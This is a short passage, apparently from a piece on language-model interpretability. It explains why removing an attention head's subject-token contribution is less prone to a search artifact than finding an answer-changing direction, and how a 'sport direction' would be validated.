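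Removing a head's subject-token contribution is less exposed to this problem because it subtracts a term already present in the normal run, without searching for a direction that changes the answer. A researcher who isolates a "sport direction" within that contribution would need to compare its natural variation between athletes with the change the patch makes, then test the same direction on other relations and on code.
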